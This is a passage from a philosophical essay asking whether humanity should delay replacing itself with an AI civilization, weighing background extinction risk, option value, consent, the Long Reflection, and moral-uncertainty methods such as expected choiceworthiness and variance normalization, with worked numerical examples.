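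### Background risk as the price of waiting

Suppose the background risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year. That is five million times Ord's estimate of the annual loss from delay, one part in five billion, so the risk of catastrophe is a far more important reason to hurry than the loss of galaxies. The chance of getting through *t* years safely is 0.999 to the power *t*. In the worked example, the break-even loss at even odds was one third, and the cumulative risk reaches that level in about 405 years. For someone who is 95% sure that the AI civilization would be good, the break-even loss was 2.6%, which the cumulative risk reaches in only 26 years.

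| Background risk per year | Longest wait at even odds | Longest wait if 95% sure of AI | Longest wait if 99.9% sure of AI |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 4,050 years | 260 years | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 405 years | 26 years | 6 months |
| 1% | 40 years | 2.6 years | 18 days |

Growiec and Prettner cite two estimates that imply a yearly risk without AI. In February 2025, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 9% on average, with about eight percentage points due to AI. That leaves about 0.013% a year from other causes. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* was one in six over a century, with about ten points due to AI, which leaves about 0.07% a year. Someone who is 95% sure of AI could wait up to about 190 years on the Metaculus figure and 38 on Ord's. For someone who is 50% sure, the limits are about 3,000 and 590 years.

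A thousand-year wait looks much less safe when we count the risk to humanity's survival as well as the lost galaxies. Humanity would have about an 87% chance of surviving the wait at the Metaculus rate, 50% at Ord's rate and 37% at a risk of 0.1% a year.

Both estimates are rough. Metaculus users have little reason to predict extinction, because nobody would be left to care about their scores, so their figure may be too low. But survivors of a near-extinction might rebuild and still be able to create an AI civilization.

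Even after complete human extinction, another civilization might eventually occupy this part of the universe. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilization on Earth if most other mammals survived. If no species did so, he puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at around 50%. He suggests that preventing human extinction might therefore be worth 75% less than it seems, if these other civilizations would be as good as a human one. In the worked example, a catastrophe would then leave an expected value of 0.75 instead of 0. With a background risk of 0.1%, the longest wait would rise from 405 to about 1,100 years at even odds, and from 26 to 43 years for someone who is 95% sure of AI.

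These limits also hold only if replacing humanity would end the background risk. If an AI civilization were just as likely to destroy itself, that risk would not be a reason to hurry. Bostrom expects an aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, but he warns that systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous by helping people make such weapons or raising the stakes between rival countries. The background risk may therefore justify building more advanced AI, but it justifies replacing humanity only if AI cannot provide enough protection under human control.

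*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives another reason to expect a lower risk during a deliberate wait. Humanity itself creates almost all the existential risks it faces over the next thousand years, so a world that could organize a lasting pause on AI could probably control the others too. This is a good reason not to apply today's risk estimates unchanged to a world that cooperates much better. But the ability to enforce a pause on AI may not fully carry over to other risks. A small group might engineer a dangerous virus in an ordinary laboratory, which would be harder for inspectors to find than a large data center.

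### Losing the choice while humanity survives

A permanent ban on AI would do less damage than a catastrophe, because humans would keep their own future. At even odds, that future is worth 1, the same as replacing humanity now, so a ban, however likely, wouldn't make waiting the worse choice. But for someone 95% sure of AI, replacing humanity now is worth 1.9, so a ban would be a large loss.

The general rule is that waiting remains better if the chance of losing the choice is below

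(*W* − *N*) / (*W* − *X*)

where *W* is the value of waiting if nothing goes wrong, *N* is the value of replacing humanity now, and *X* is the value of what happens if people lose the choice. For a ban at 95% confidence, this gives (1.95 − 1.9) / (1.95 − 1), or about 5.3%. The table applies the rule to other ways of losing the choice, supposing that a permanent tyranny would be as bad as a normal human future would be good.

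| What happens during the wait | Highest acceptable chance at even odds | Highest acceptable chance if 95% sure of AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| A catastrophe ends both futures | 33% | 2.6% |
| A ban on AI becomes permanent | 100% | 5.3% |
| A human tyranny becomes permanent | 20% | 1.7% |
| Someone installs an AI civilization half as likely to be good | 50% | 5% |

A confident successionist therefore has reason to worry about all four, while someone who is unsure about AI should worry much more about a tyranny than a ban. The last row also shows when it makes sense to act before someone less careful does. For people who are 95% sure of their own AI, even a small chance of being overtaken is enough to justify going ahead, and rival developers may each be this sure of their own systems.

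Ord's figure for risks other than AI also adds up to about 0.7% over ten years. For someone who is 95% sure, this lowers the acceptable chance of a ban from 5.3% to 3.9%.

### When further waiting stops paying

People who learn while they wait need a rule for when to stop waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarizes a rule from a simple model by Binder (2021). The model balances the background risk that accumulates before superintelligence against the one-off risk of launching it. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

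Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year. Waiting another year for research is clearly worthwhile if it would raise the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 88%, a relative improvement of 10%. If it would raise the chance only from 99% to 99.05%, the relative improvement is about 0.05%, which is less than the background risk, so people should launch.

If the risk of a failed launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch under Binder's rule is after about 38 years, when the risk is about 0.9%. With the same rate of safety progress, the best time in Bostrom's model for people alive today was after 9.4 years, at a risk of almost 19%. Bostrom's model includes the 2.5% of living people who would die in each year of delay, while Binder's includes only the 0.1% chance per year of losing the whole future.

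In AI succession, a successful launch would mean creating a good AI civilization. But Binder's rule assumes that humanity must launch eventually. If the background risk never falls, humans will eventually die out, so even a dangerous gamble becomes better than waiting forever. If people can reduce the background risk towards zero, they no longer have to gamble, and they can keep a good human future for as long as they doubt that an AI one would be better.

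The rule also helps explain why one actor might go ahead when humanity as a whole should wait. A government that cares mainly about its own survival, and sees a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war, would use 1% as its background risk. In the same example, it would launch after about 17 years and accept a risk of almost 9%. Safety research could then make everyone else less safe if it reduced the risk just enough for that government to launch.

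## Whether the later choice would be made, and made better

Keeping a choice open is worth something only if somebody eventually makes it. Even if the world stays free and avoids catastrophe, each generation might put the decision off, or decide no more wisely than people would today.

### The same objection in every century

The first premise of the argument for waiting is that people alive today have moral claims that replacing them would violate. But the people alive in 3026 will have the same claims. If those claims rule out replacement then too, respecting them means never replacing humanity, and successionists never get the AI civilization that waiting was supposed to leave open to them.

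This matters most to a believer in the total view who has agreed to wait out of courtesy. On Ord's figure, a century's delay loses 0.000002% of the reachable galaxies, which seems a small loss for respecting eight billion people. But if every generation reasons the same way, replacement never happens, and the whole difference in value between an AI future and a human-led one is lost, even though each generation's own delay loses almost nothing. In the example where the AI future is worth 2 and the human-led one is worth 1, that is half of all the value.

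The prudential argument has the same weakness, because evidence in favor of an AI civilization is useless if nobody is ever permitted to act on it. Defenders of waiting who want to offer successionists a real prospect of an AI civilization therefore need a way to create one without wronging anyone alive at the time.

### Consent

People can give up their own rights, so replacement would wrong nobody if everyone agreed to it. But a majority cannot give up the rights of a minority, and unanimity is practically impossible among billions of people. If ten billion people were alive and each had a one in a billion chance of refusing, ten would refuse on average, and the chance that everyone agreed would be about one in 22,000.

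The people who refused could stay and keep their homes and their government. Some humans would then still have a say, so humanity would not have been replaced.

Agreement could also be a poor guide to what people would want on reflection. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Wei Dai (2026) lists flaws that he thinks make humans unfit to build superintelligence yet, including how easily flattery and plausible philosophical arguments mislead them. A generation that grew up with AI teachers might consent to replacement because the teachers had recommended it, and children could not validly consent at all.

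### Fewer births

Shiller's proposal does not need unanimous consent, because each couple decides only whether to have human children. If every generation were half the size of the last, a population of eight billion would fall to one person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

People who kept having children would make up a growing share of the population. Suppose that 99% of people have one child per couple, the other 1% have three, and children go on to have families the same size as their parents'. After five generations the population would be about 860 million, and more than 600 million of them would descend from the 1%. After ten generations it would be back up to 4.6 billion. The decline would continue only if many children of large families chose small ones. In this example, a third of them would have to do so in each generation to stop the large-family group from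 growing.

A voluntary decline might therefore leave the world to the people who least wanted to be replaced. A government could prevent this by limiting births, but that would violate the rights the plan was supposed to respect.

### An AI civilization somewhere else

Humans and AIs might not have to compete for the same resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and about four of them move out of reach each year. If humans kept the Milky Way, an AI civilization would lose about as much as it would from a three-month delay. If they kept only the Solar System, the loss would equal that from a delay of about a ten-thousandth of a second. Anyone who would accept a year's delay to respect human claims should accept either of these smaller losses too.

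For people who mainly want a great AI civilization to exist, this kind of division removes the need for replacement. Shiller's point that artificial creatures would use resources more efficiently than humans matters on a crowded planet, but it matters very little if humans keep one galaxy in 20 billion. A successionist who still wanted humans gone would need another reason, such as a belief that humans would be dangerous neighbors. The division also solves the problem of successive generations, because nobody would need to take away the home that later humans would inherit.

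Humans might not be able to keep their share. Readers of Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, discussed a similar bargain. One imagined humanity split equally into groups that cared most about liberty, earned reward and bliss, each of which would think a universe devoted to another group's ideal was worse than extinction. An author replied that the groups would gain a lot from compromise and probably wouldn't keep fighting until one had won. The reader doubted that any mechanism could make groups with such different values keep a bargain. Humans would be in a weaker position than any of those groups, because they would have one galaxy and the AIs would have billions. Humans would be safe only if the AIs kept their word or if a galaxy is much easier to defend than to attack.

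Dividing the universe also leaves open the question of when to do it. Nobody could recall the AIs once they had spread, so handing them almost all the galaxies would be nearly as irreversible as replacement. The claims of people on Earth would no longer be a reason to wait, but uncertainty about the AIs would still be one. In the worked example, an AI civilization with almost everything is worth 2 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and people who learn which it is before choosing can expect 1.5. An equal split made today would be worth 1.5 if the AI civilization was good and 0.5 if it was bad. This would avoid the worst result, but its average of 1 is lower than the 1.5 people could expect if they found out first.

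### The Long Reflection and its critics

Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity set aside a long period for finding out what is valuable. In *The Precipice*, Ord divides the future into three stages. Humanity first reduces existential risk to a low level and keeps it there, then takes its time to consider what it really wants, and only then sets out to achieve its potential. Ord calls the second stage the Long Reflection, and MacAskill has suggested that it might last a million years.

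The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). Large changes, he argues, usually come from many small local choices in the same direction, which within a few decades add up to something extremely hard to reverse. Hanson thinks preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, enough to be called "world government". Ord had hoped to need only enough binding international rules to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone.

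Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. He quotes another critic, Felix Stocker, who asks why people able to spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project would ever want to stop.

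Ord replied in 2026, in a discussion under Dai's essay, that Hanson was attacking a straw man. He said that he and MacAskill wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity through the galaxy, until people knew that the risk was low or unavoidable, and that they had never proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. Ord would keep the reflection informal, because an official process might get stuck. He thinks it should ideally last thousands of years, with people using narrower, safer tools in the meantime, such as programs that check proofs.

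This reply is a good answer to the charge that waiting would freeze society, but Hanson's point about small choices still applies to a gradual handover. If control passes to AI through thousands of separate decisions by hospitals, armies and tax offices, no single decision is the radical step the rule forbids. A government could require each institution to show every year that its staff can still run it without AI. That would be less intrusive than approving every use of AI, but it would become more expensive as fewer people remembered how to do the work.

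Dai disagrees with Ord that humanity can make itself secure first and reflect afterwards. He thinks people as flawed as today's might end the reflection too early out of overconfidence, or let it settle on the wrong values. The EA Forum's reference page *Long reflection* raises the related objection that measures against existential risk often reduce the range of moral options. For instance, a worldwide inspectorate strong enough to stop every secret weapons laboratory could also stop people from trying new ways to live. If so, humanity would have to pursue safety and open choices together and accept less of each.

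Hanson's worry about a permanent veto depends on the voting rule. Suppose ten blocs of countries vote on an AI civilization, and each independently approves a good one 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. If all ten must agree, they will approve a good one only 35% of the time. If seven are enough, they will approve a good one 99% of the time and a bad one only 1% of the time. But these figures assume that the blocs' mistakes are independent. If all ten took advice from the same few AI systems, they could all make the same mistake.

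### Learning by thinking and learning by use

A period of reflection spent mostly in seminars might teach people very little. Barnett thinks AI is becoming safer through use instead of abstract thought, as planes and cars did. He points out that language models have become better at doing what users want as more people have used them. The commenter titotal agreed that people adapt to technology as it spreads, but added that adapting is harder when change is very fast. Learning from use is therefore a weak argument for speeding AI up.

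Economists have modeled both kinds of learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a new technology may turn out to be disastrous, that some industries will then be unable to give it up, and that the danger becomes apparent over time whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their model, the longer people go without seeing signs of disaster, the less likely they think it is. If they start out believing there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disastrous technology has a 5% chance of revealing its danger each year, their estimate will fall to about 13% after ten years without such signs and 5% after thirty.

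They also found that society should often adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. This is because their model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because faster growth makes a short delay matter less compared with the gains still to come. So a successionist who expects AI to create enormous value has less reason to hurry, provided that a bad AI civilization would be worse the more capable it was. This part of the argument does not apply if a bad one would simply be empty.

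Gans assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, and his results depend on whether they can stop. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, a harmful AI also does damage of 4 in each, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If using AI would teach them nothing, people should adopt it when the chance of harm is below 25%. If they can give it up after the first period, they should adopt it fully at any chance below 39% (after correcting a sign in his formula), since they will quickly find out if it is harmful and stop. If they cannot give it up, they should adopt it fully only when the chance is below 15%, and at 25% they should adopt it halfway.

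In Gans's model, full adoption reveals at the end of the first period whether the technology is harmful, but if adoption is permanent, the people who discover the harm have to live with it. Gans also finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them beforehand, but liability does not help with replacement, because no court can make a company compensate people who no longer exist.

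A small irreversible step might still teach something about a large one. People could permanently grant AIs one distant star system and watch how they lived there. This would be closer to a full handover than a trial that humans could end at any time. But the AIs might behave well only because they had a powerful neighbor, and superintelligent colonists might spread to other star systems, which would turn the experiment into a full handover.

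Both models also assume that people eventually notice harm. People living alongside AIs would notice sabotage or a collapse in wages, but they might never notice that the AIs had no experiences, because AIs without consciousness could run a civilization smoothly and describe themselves as happy. A century without bad news would then be no evidence that the AIs were conscious, however widely people used them. People can answer many questions about how AIs behave by using them, but they would need a tested theory of consciousness to learn whether an AI civilization was worth 2 or 0.

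A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, warned that every step of an argument may be wrong, so people who reason for too long without checking their conclusions against the world are likely to make a serious mistake. If an argument has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 36%. Values also need to be checked against experience. A commenter on Dai's essay described a student who trains for ten years to be a doctor and discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. People may similarly need to live with AIs for generations before they know what they want to leave to them.

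### Whether later people would judge better

Ord is optimistic about later generations because of the moral progress of the past three thousand years, which happened even though few people had the freedom to think about moral questions. Dai also bases his main hope on that progress, but he calls it mysterious and does not assume it will continue. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, overrate their ability at both, and care more about status than they admit. He expects these flaws to be hard to fix even with AI's help.

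One of his readers thought the progress was mostly due to technology. A rich person in 1526 had more use for slaves than a rich person has today, and television made it riskier for famous people to behave badly in public. The reader saw little improvement where decency is still inconvenient, as in the treatment of farm animals. If this is right, later people's opinions about AI succession will depend on what suits them. A generation that lived comfortably off AI labor would have a motive to conclude that AIs had no claim on the future, whatever the evidence.

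*For A Deep Reflection* expects AI to improve people's judgment quickly, and argues that at some point it might help them make more moral progress in a few years than they would make alone in a thousand. The essay points out that if people had settled space a few centuries ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and it sees no reason to think the present generation is the first without a serious moral blind spot. It also illustrates how much could depend on a question in ethics. Some philosophers hold that a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a certain threshold. If the threshold is 5, a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 count as a loss of four trillion, while on the total view they count as a gain of one trillion.

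Recent research gives some support to the idea that AI can contribute to such questions. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reexamined a test in which philosophers had listed what a good analysis of each moral dilemma should include. Leading models covered only about 70% of the items when they wrote an open-ended analysis. When Zhu and Lazar asked three of them to write lists instead, as the philosophers had, the models covered between 84% and 89%. In 100 of the cases, lists by 11 models contained more than twice as many points missing from the philosophers' lists as the philosophers' lists contained points missing from the models'.

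But the results are better evidence of the models' knowledge than of their judgment. A small, older model with three billion parameters covered 81% of the items, almost as many as the most advanced models did, so the task may mainly reward listing the usual considerations. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were unique to each side, and its own lists came out furthest ahead. Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2026 experiment in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%.

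All of these tests measure how well models analyze a dilemma, not whether people make better moral decisions after consulting one. They might not, even if the model reasons well. People might defer to it without understanding its arguments, or ask again until it agreed with them. An AI adviser could also have an interest in whether AI replaces humanity. MacAskill has suggested that AIs supply arguments while people make the final judgments, but this protects people only if they can still tell a good argument from one that is merely persuasive.

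### Whose values the later choice would serve

Barnett argues that delay preserves option value only for someone who trusts human values, because leaving the decision to later generations of humans favors what humans happen to care about. Most humans do not try to maximize total welfare, so someone who holds the total view has no guarantee that later generations would create the AI civilization, even if it were better.

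The worked example shows how much trust is needed. At even odds, suppose that later people would approve a good AI civilization with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *c*, where "good" and "bad" are defined by the values of the person deciding whether to wait. The option value is then

(*a* − *c*) / 2

| How later people decide | Chance they approve a good AI civilization | Chance they approve a bad one | Option value |
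|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With good evidence and similar values | 90% | 10% | 0.4 |
| By convenience alone | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| By refusing every time | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| By choosing the AIs that flatter them most | 30% | 60% | −0.15 |

Waiting can be worthwhile to someone even if later people do not share all of that person's values, as long as they are more likely to approve an AI civilization that person would call good than one that person would call bad. The last row is the exception to the rule that an option is never worth less than nothing, because the rule applies only to people who will make the later choice themselves. Someone who leaves the choice to others may be worse off for having waited.

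Brauner and Grosse-Holz considered a similar question: whether to prevent human extinction, given that humanity might go on to fill space with suffering. They saw little option value in keeping humanity going so that its descendants could decide not to settle space. They expect most of the harm to come from futures in which the people or machines in charge are indifferent or malicious, and such rulers would choose worse than people would now. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* quotes them in support of its main claim. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing extreme suffering and argues that a future run by careful altruists would already have avoided most bad outcomes.

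Even so, Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that preventing extinction is probably good, partly because future people are very unlikely to value exactly what people today consider bad. This makes the last row of the table less likely than the rows with an option value of zero. The last row is still possible, because later people could share today's values and still be deceived about which AIs had good lives.

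Their objection applies to AI succession because a good AI civilization would be the greatest improvement in a world with cruel human rulers, but those rulers would be the least willing to give up power. Suppose that such rulers might take over during the wait and would never step aside, making the human future as bad as it would otherwise have been good. Suppose also that if they don't take over, the people in the first row of the table will decide, so that waiting is worth 1.4. Waiting is then better than replacing humanity now only if the chance of such a takeover is below one in six.

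Distrust of later people is a reason to act now only if those who would act now are better. If humanity's successors were chosen this decade, a few competing companies and governments would choose them, not the philosophers and forum users who debate option value. Those companies and governments would also know less than later decision-makers. If the AI civilization they created had only a 30% chance of being good, replacing humanity now would be worth 0.6 instead of 1. If later people still faced even odds, waiting would be better as long as the chance of cruel rulers was below one in three.

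## When moral uncertainty favors waiting

Suppose a woman's *credence*, or degree of confidence, is 60% in the total view and 40% in the rights view. The simplest rule is to act on the theory she finds most likely. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) rejects this rule, partly because the result depends on how she counts theories. If she notices that two versions of the total view differ over what makes a life good, she may divide her 60% between them, say 30% each. The rights view is then the theory she finds most likely, although the case for replacement has not changed.

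She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, but that rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. If an act has a 51% chance of being slightly better than the alternative and a 49% chance of being a grave wrong, going ahead seems reckless.

### Expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues use *choiceworthiness* for the strength of the reasons to choose an option on a given moral theory. To find an option's *expected choiceworthiness*, a person multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. They recommend choosing the option with the highest total, at least when the theories are comparable. Suppose replacing humanity is 1 point better than waiting on the total view and 10 points worse on the rights view. The woman's total for replacement, relative to waiting, is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so she should wait even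 though she thinks the total view is more likely.

This method treats doubt about morality like doubt about facts. One argument for this is that people cannot always tell the two apart. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is unsure whether a chicken is a person, and does not know whether her doubt is about chickens or about the meaning of "person". People who wonder whether an AI matters morally may be in the same position, and it would be odd if they had to identify which kind of doubt they had before deciding anything.

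Some philosophers think people should do what the true moral theory requires, whatever they believe. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, call this view "singularly unhelpful" to anyone who does not know which theory is true.

Assigning the points is the hard part, because neither theory includes a way to convert its values into the other's. The 1 and the 10 above are invented, but sometimes the choice does not depend on the exact numbers.

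### When both views favor waiting

On the rights view, replacing humanity now wrongs billions of people, whereas waiting wrongs none of them. If waiting is also better on the total view, it has the higher expected choiceworthiness however we divide our credence between the two views and however we compare the stakes across them. Even if the two options were equal on the total view, any credence in the rights view, however small, would give waiting the higher expected choiceworthiness.

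If lost galaxies were the only downside of delay, waiting would need to achieve very little to be worthwhile. Suppose it raised expected cosmic value by one part in a million, because people learned something or made AI slightly safer. At Ord's loss rate of one part in five billion a year, that gain would offset 5,000 years of delay.

Background risk makes the test much harder to pass. At 0.07% a year, the rate implied by Ord's estimates for risks other than AI, the same gain would justify waiting only about twelve and a half hours. To justify a longer wait, there must be a real chance that waiting will avoid a mistake. In the worked example, an AI civilization is worth either 2 or 0, and a human-led future is worth 1. On the total view, a person who will learn the AI civilization's true value should wait if her confidence that it is 2 is below the figure in the table.

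| Length of wait | Confidence limit at 0.013% risk a year | Confidence limit at 0.07% risk a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 years | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| 100 years | 97% | 87% |
| 500 years | 88% | 54% |

Someone who holds the total view and is 80% sure of AI can agree with a defender of rights to wait a century, provided that a century is long enough to settle the question. They don't have to agree on how bad it is to dispossess someone or what a potential life is worth. Someone with a person-affecting view can join them if people alive today get the medicine that AI makes possible.

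They agree only on the next step, because the people alive after the wait will have rights too. Until then, the defender of rights doesn't object to keeping the possibility of an AI civilization open.

### What moral knowledge is worth

People who wait may learn about ethics as well as AI. MacAskill and colleagues define the value of moral information as the expected choiceworthiness of deciding with the information minus that of deciding without it. This definition applies the option value formula to uncertainty about moral theories.

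Their main example is a foundation with $10 million to spend on either malaria nets or better conditions for hens. Its leader is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, but if they do, the money would do 38 times as much good for hens as it would if spent on nets. She should be willing to spend 27% of the budget to learn for certain whether they do. If she expects philosophical argument to give the right answer only 90% of the time, she should spend at most 18.5%. At 75% the limit is 2.9%, and at 70% she should spend nothing, because no result would change her decision.

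The same calculation works for succession. Suppose everyone knows that, on the total view, an AI civilization would be worth 2 and a human-led future 1. Someone has 80% credence in the total view and 20% in the rights view, on which they score replacement at −1 and a human-led future at 1. Replacing humanity now has an expected score of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, and never replacing it has a score of 1. If they could learn which theory was true before choosing, their expected score would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8.

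Moral knowledge is therefore worth 0.4 to him, and he should wait for it if waiting destroys less than 22% of future value. At a background risk of 0.07% a year, he could wait about 360 years. If moral inquiry gives the right answer only 80% of the time, the limit falls to 10%, or about 155 years. If it is right less than two thirds of the time, he would go ahead whatever the result.

A successionist therefore cannot refute the case for waiting just by proving that AIs would have wonderful lives, because doubt about the rights of existing people would remain. But people put little effort into resolving such doubts. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its output on the question of what people ought to do.

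### When a tiny fraction is an enormous number

Moral views no longer agree on waiting if it is slightly worse on the total view, as it may be for someone who is already confident in AI or expects to learn nothing. One might argue that she should still wait, since replacement might be a terrible wrong and waiting loses almost nothing.

MacAskill and colleagues criticize a similar argument for vegetarianism. Some philosophers claimed that eating meat might be wrong but eating vegetables certainly isn't. On the total view, however, buying meat may be the better act if it causes farmers to raise animals with fairly happy lives. Avoiding meat therefore carries a moral risk too. Waiting also carries one, because on the total view the lives lost through delay count fully.

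Bostrom estimates that a year's delay loses 10³⁶ potential lives if simulated people count and 10²¹ if only biological humans do. (His rounded rates per second give about 3 × 10³⁶ and 3 × 10²⁰, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Even 10²¹ is 125 billion potential lives for each of the eight billion people alive today.

If losing one potential life on the total view counts as much as wronging one person on the rights view, the total view determines the choice even at very low credence. Suppose that, on the total view, waiting is worse than replacing humanity now by the equivalent of one year's delay. Then anyone whose credence in that view is above about one in 125 billion should replace humanity now. If wronging a person counts a million times as much as losing a potential life, the threshold rises only to about one in 125,000.

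If we ignore the loss from delay because it is a tiny fraction of the lives a future could contain, we must also ignore everyone alive today, because they are a far smaller fraction. A supercluster of biological humans would contain about 10³⁰ lives over a billion years. A year's delay loses one billionth of those lives, while today's eight billion people are equal to less than one part in 10²⁰ of them.

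This changes little even if one doubts that anyone will settle space. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) point out in *The case for strong longtermism* that the expected number of lives tends to depend mostly on the largest future a person takes seriously. In one of their scenarios, biological humans fill the Milky Way, with 10²⁵ lives per century. If that scenario has only a 0.01% chance, and a year's delay means one year less at full size, the delay still loses 10¹⁹ expected lives, or more than a billion for each person alive.

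Greaves and Ord studied how such numbers affect people who are unsure which outcomes are better. They compared the total view with a person-affecting view that counts only people already alive, and assumed that both give the same value to a change in a living person's welfare. In one case, the present generation can give up 0.1% of its welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity has another million years ahead of it, people should make the sacrifice when their credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view. In another case, people can accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century to settle 100,000 planets, and a credence of about one in 100 million in the total view is enough to justify doing so.

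These results concern theories about which outcomes are better. The rights view is about what people may do, and someone who holds it can agree that an AI civilization would be the better outcome. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen notes that finding the best prospect for the far future does not logically establish that one ought to choose it. Greaves and MacAskill try to close this gap with a "stakes-sensitivity argument", which relies on the whole future vastly exceeding the near term.

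As it stands, their argument does not support replacing humanity. They ask how a society should spend its money or a person should choose a career, and they compare only benefits that can be achieved without net harm in the near future. Replacing humanity would cause the kind of harm they exclude. A successionist needs the much stronger claim that enormous stakes can justify killing or dispossessing everyone.

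A large population can also count against an AI civilization, because some moral views treat a new life as a loss if its welfare is below a certain threshold. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence between such a view and the total view, which sets the threshold at zero, has the same effect as holding a single view with a threshold in between. For example, 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a threshold of 5 have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a threshold of 1. An AI civilization whose members each had a welfare of 0.5 would then count as a loss, and a larger one as a greater loss.

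### Putting the theories on one scale

Counting a life the same on both theories is only one way to compare them. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the choice with someone who believes killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting die, then begins to doubt there is any difference. She could conclude that letting die is as bad as she thought killing was, or that killing is only as bad as she thought letting die was.

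Someone who moves from the rights view toward the total view can change his mind in the same two ways. He might come to think that failing to create a person is as bad as he already thought killing one was, which would make a year's delay as bad as 10²¹ killings. Or he might decide that killing is no worse than he used to think failing to create someone was. If he used to think killing was a trillion trillion times worse, he would now think a year's delay only a thousandth as bad as he once thought a single killing was.

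If he divided his credence between these two versions of the total view, the first would still dominate, because even at 1% credence it would contribute the equivalent of 10¹⁹ killings. MacAskill and colleagues find it plausible that the version with higher stakes usually decides the matter, but they worry about relying on that version when a person's credence in it is very small.

A different approach looks only at how each theory spreads its scores, not at what the theory is about. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) examines several such methods. The methods are meant to give theories "equal say", so that theories with equal credence have equal influence over a person's decisions. Critics can object that fairness is owed to people, not theories, and that more is at stake according to some theories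 than others.

Range scaling is the easiest method to apply. It makes the distance between the best and worst options the same on every theory. Suppose replacement is the worst option on the rights view and waiting is among the best. Let *L* be the share of the total view's range that waiting loses. Waiting is then better if credence in the rights view is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

| What waiting loses on the total view | Credence in rights needed to wait |
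|---|---:|
| One year of lost galaxies | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1% of the range | 1% |
| 10% of the range | 9% |
| 50% of the range | 33% |

Modest credence in the rights view is now enough to favor waiting, and almost any credence is enough if delay loses nothing but galaxies. On this scale, it is a good argument for waiting that delay loses "only a tiny fraction" of them.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject range scaling because it gives too much influence to theories that sort most acts into right and wrong with little in between. They describe a woman who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. Range scaling makes a lie under the second theory as bad as a drop from the top of that scale to the bottom, so she may not lie to a murderer at the door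 to save her family. The rights view sorts acts in a similar way, so range scaling gives it the same unfair advantage in the argument for waiting.

They tentatively prefer to equalize variance, which measures how far a theory's scores typically lie from their average. Suppose half of all possible options violate rights. Suppose also that, on the total view, one option in 100 is the best possible, one is the worst, and the rest are exactly in the middle. Equalizing variance then gives the total view about seven times as much weight, relative to the rights view, as equalizing ranges does. If waiting loses 1% of the total view's range, the credence in the rights view needed to justify waiting rises from 1% to about 7%.

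If the two extreme options are each only one in a million, the needed credence is 88%. But if waiting loses only one year's worth of galaxies, a credence of one in seven million is still enough. Under variance scaling, a small credence can therefore justify a short wait in this example despite the loss of galaxies, but not despite a serious background risk. Nobody knows the true distribution of options, so these figures show only how much the needed credence depends on it.

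The result also depends on whether people scale the theories once, across all the decisions they might face, or separately for each decision. If the only options are to replace humanity now or to wait, separate scaling makes the difference between them equally large on both theories, so waiting wins only if credence in rights is above 50%. Suppose there is a third option, never replacing humanity, and that on the total view replacement now is worth 2, waiting 1.98 and never replacing humanity 1. Range scaling then lowers the needed credence to about 2%, even if nobody wants the third option. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject separate scaling because it can lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and because it prevents any decision from being more important on one theory than on another.

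Greaves and Ord found that statistical methods of this kind make it much harder for the total view to override its rivals, though it still does on some versions.

### Fanaticism

If a life counts the same on both theories, a person who is almost certain that existing people have rights may have to help violate those rights because of a theory she barely believes. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, and many see it as a reason to reject expected choiceworthiness. Greaves and Ord say they have some sympathy with that reaction to their own results.

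The problem can also favor rights. MacAskill and colleagues describe a man who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure that he should tell it, but has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Since 1% of infinity is still infinity, he may not lie. By the same reasoning, any credence at all in an absolute right not to be killed would rule out a violent replacement, however many galaxies were at stake.

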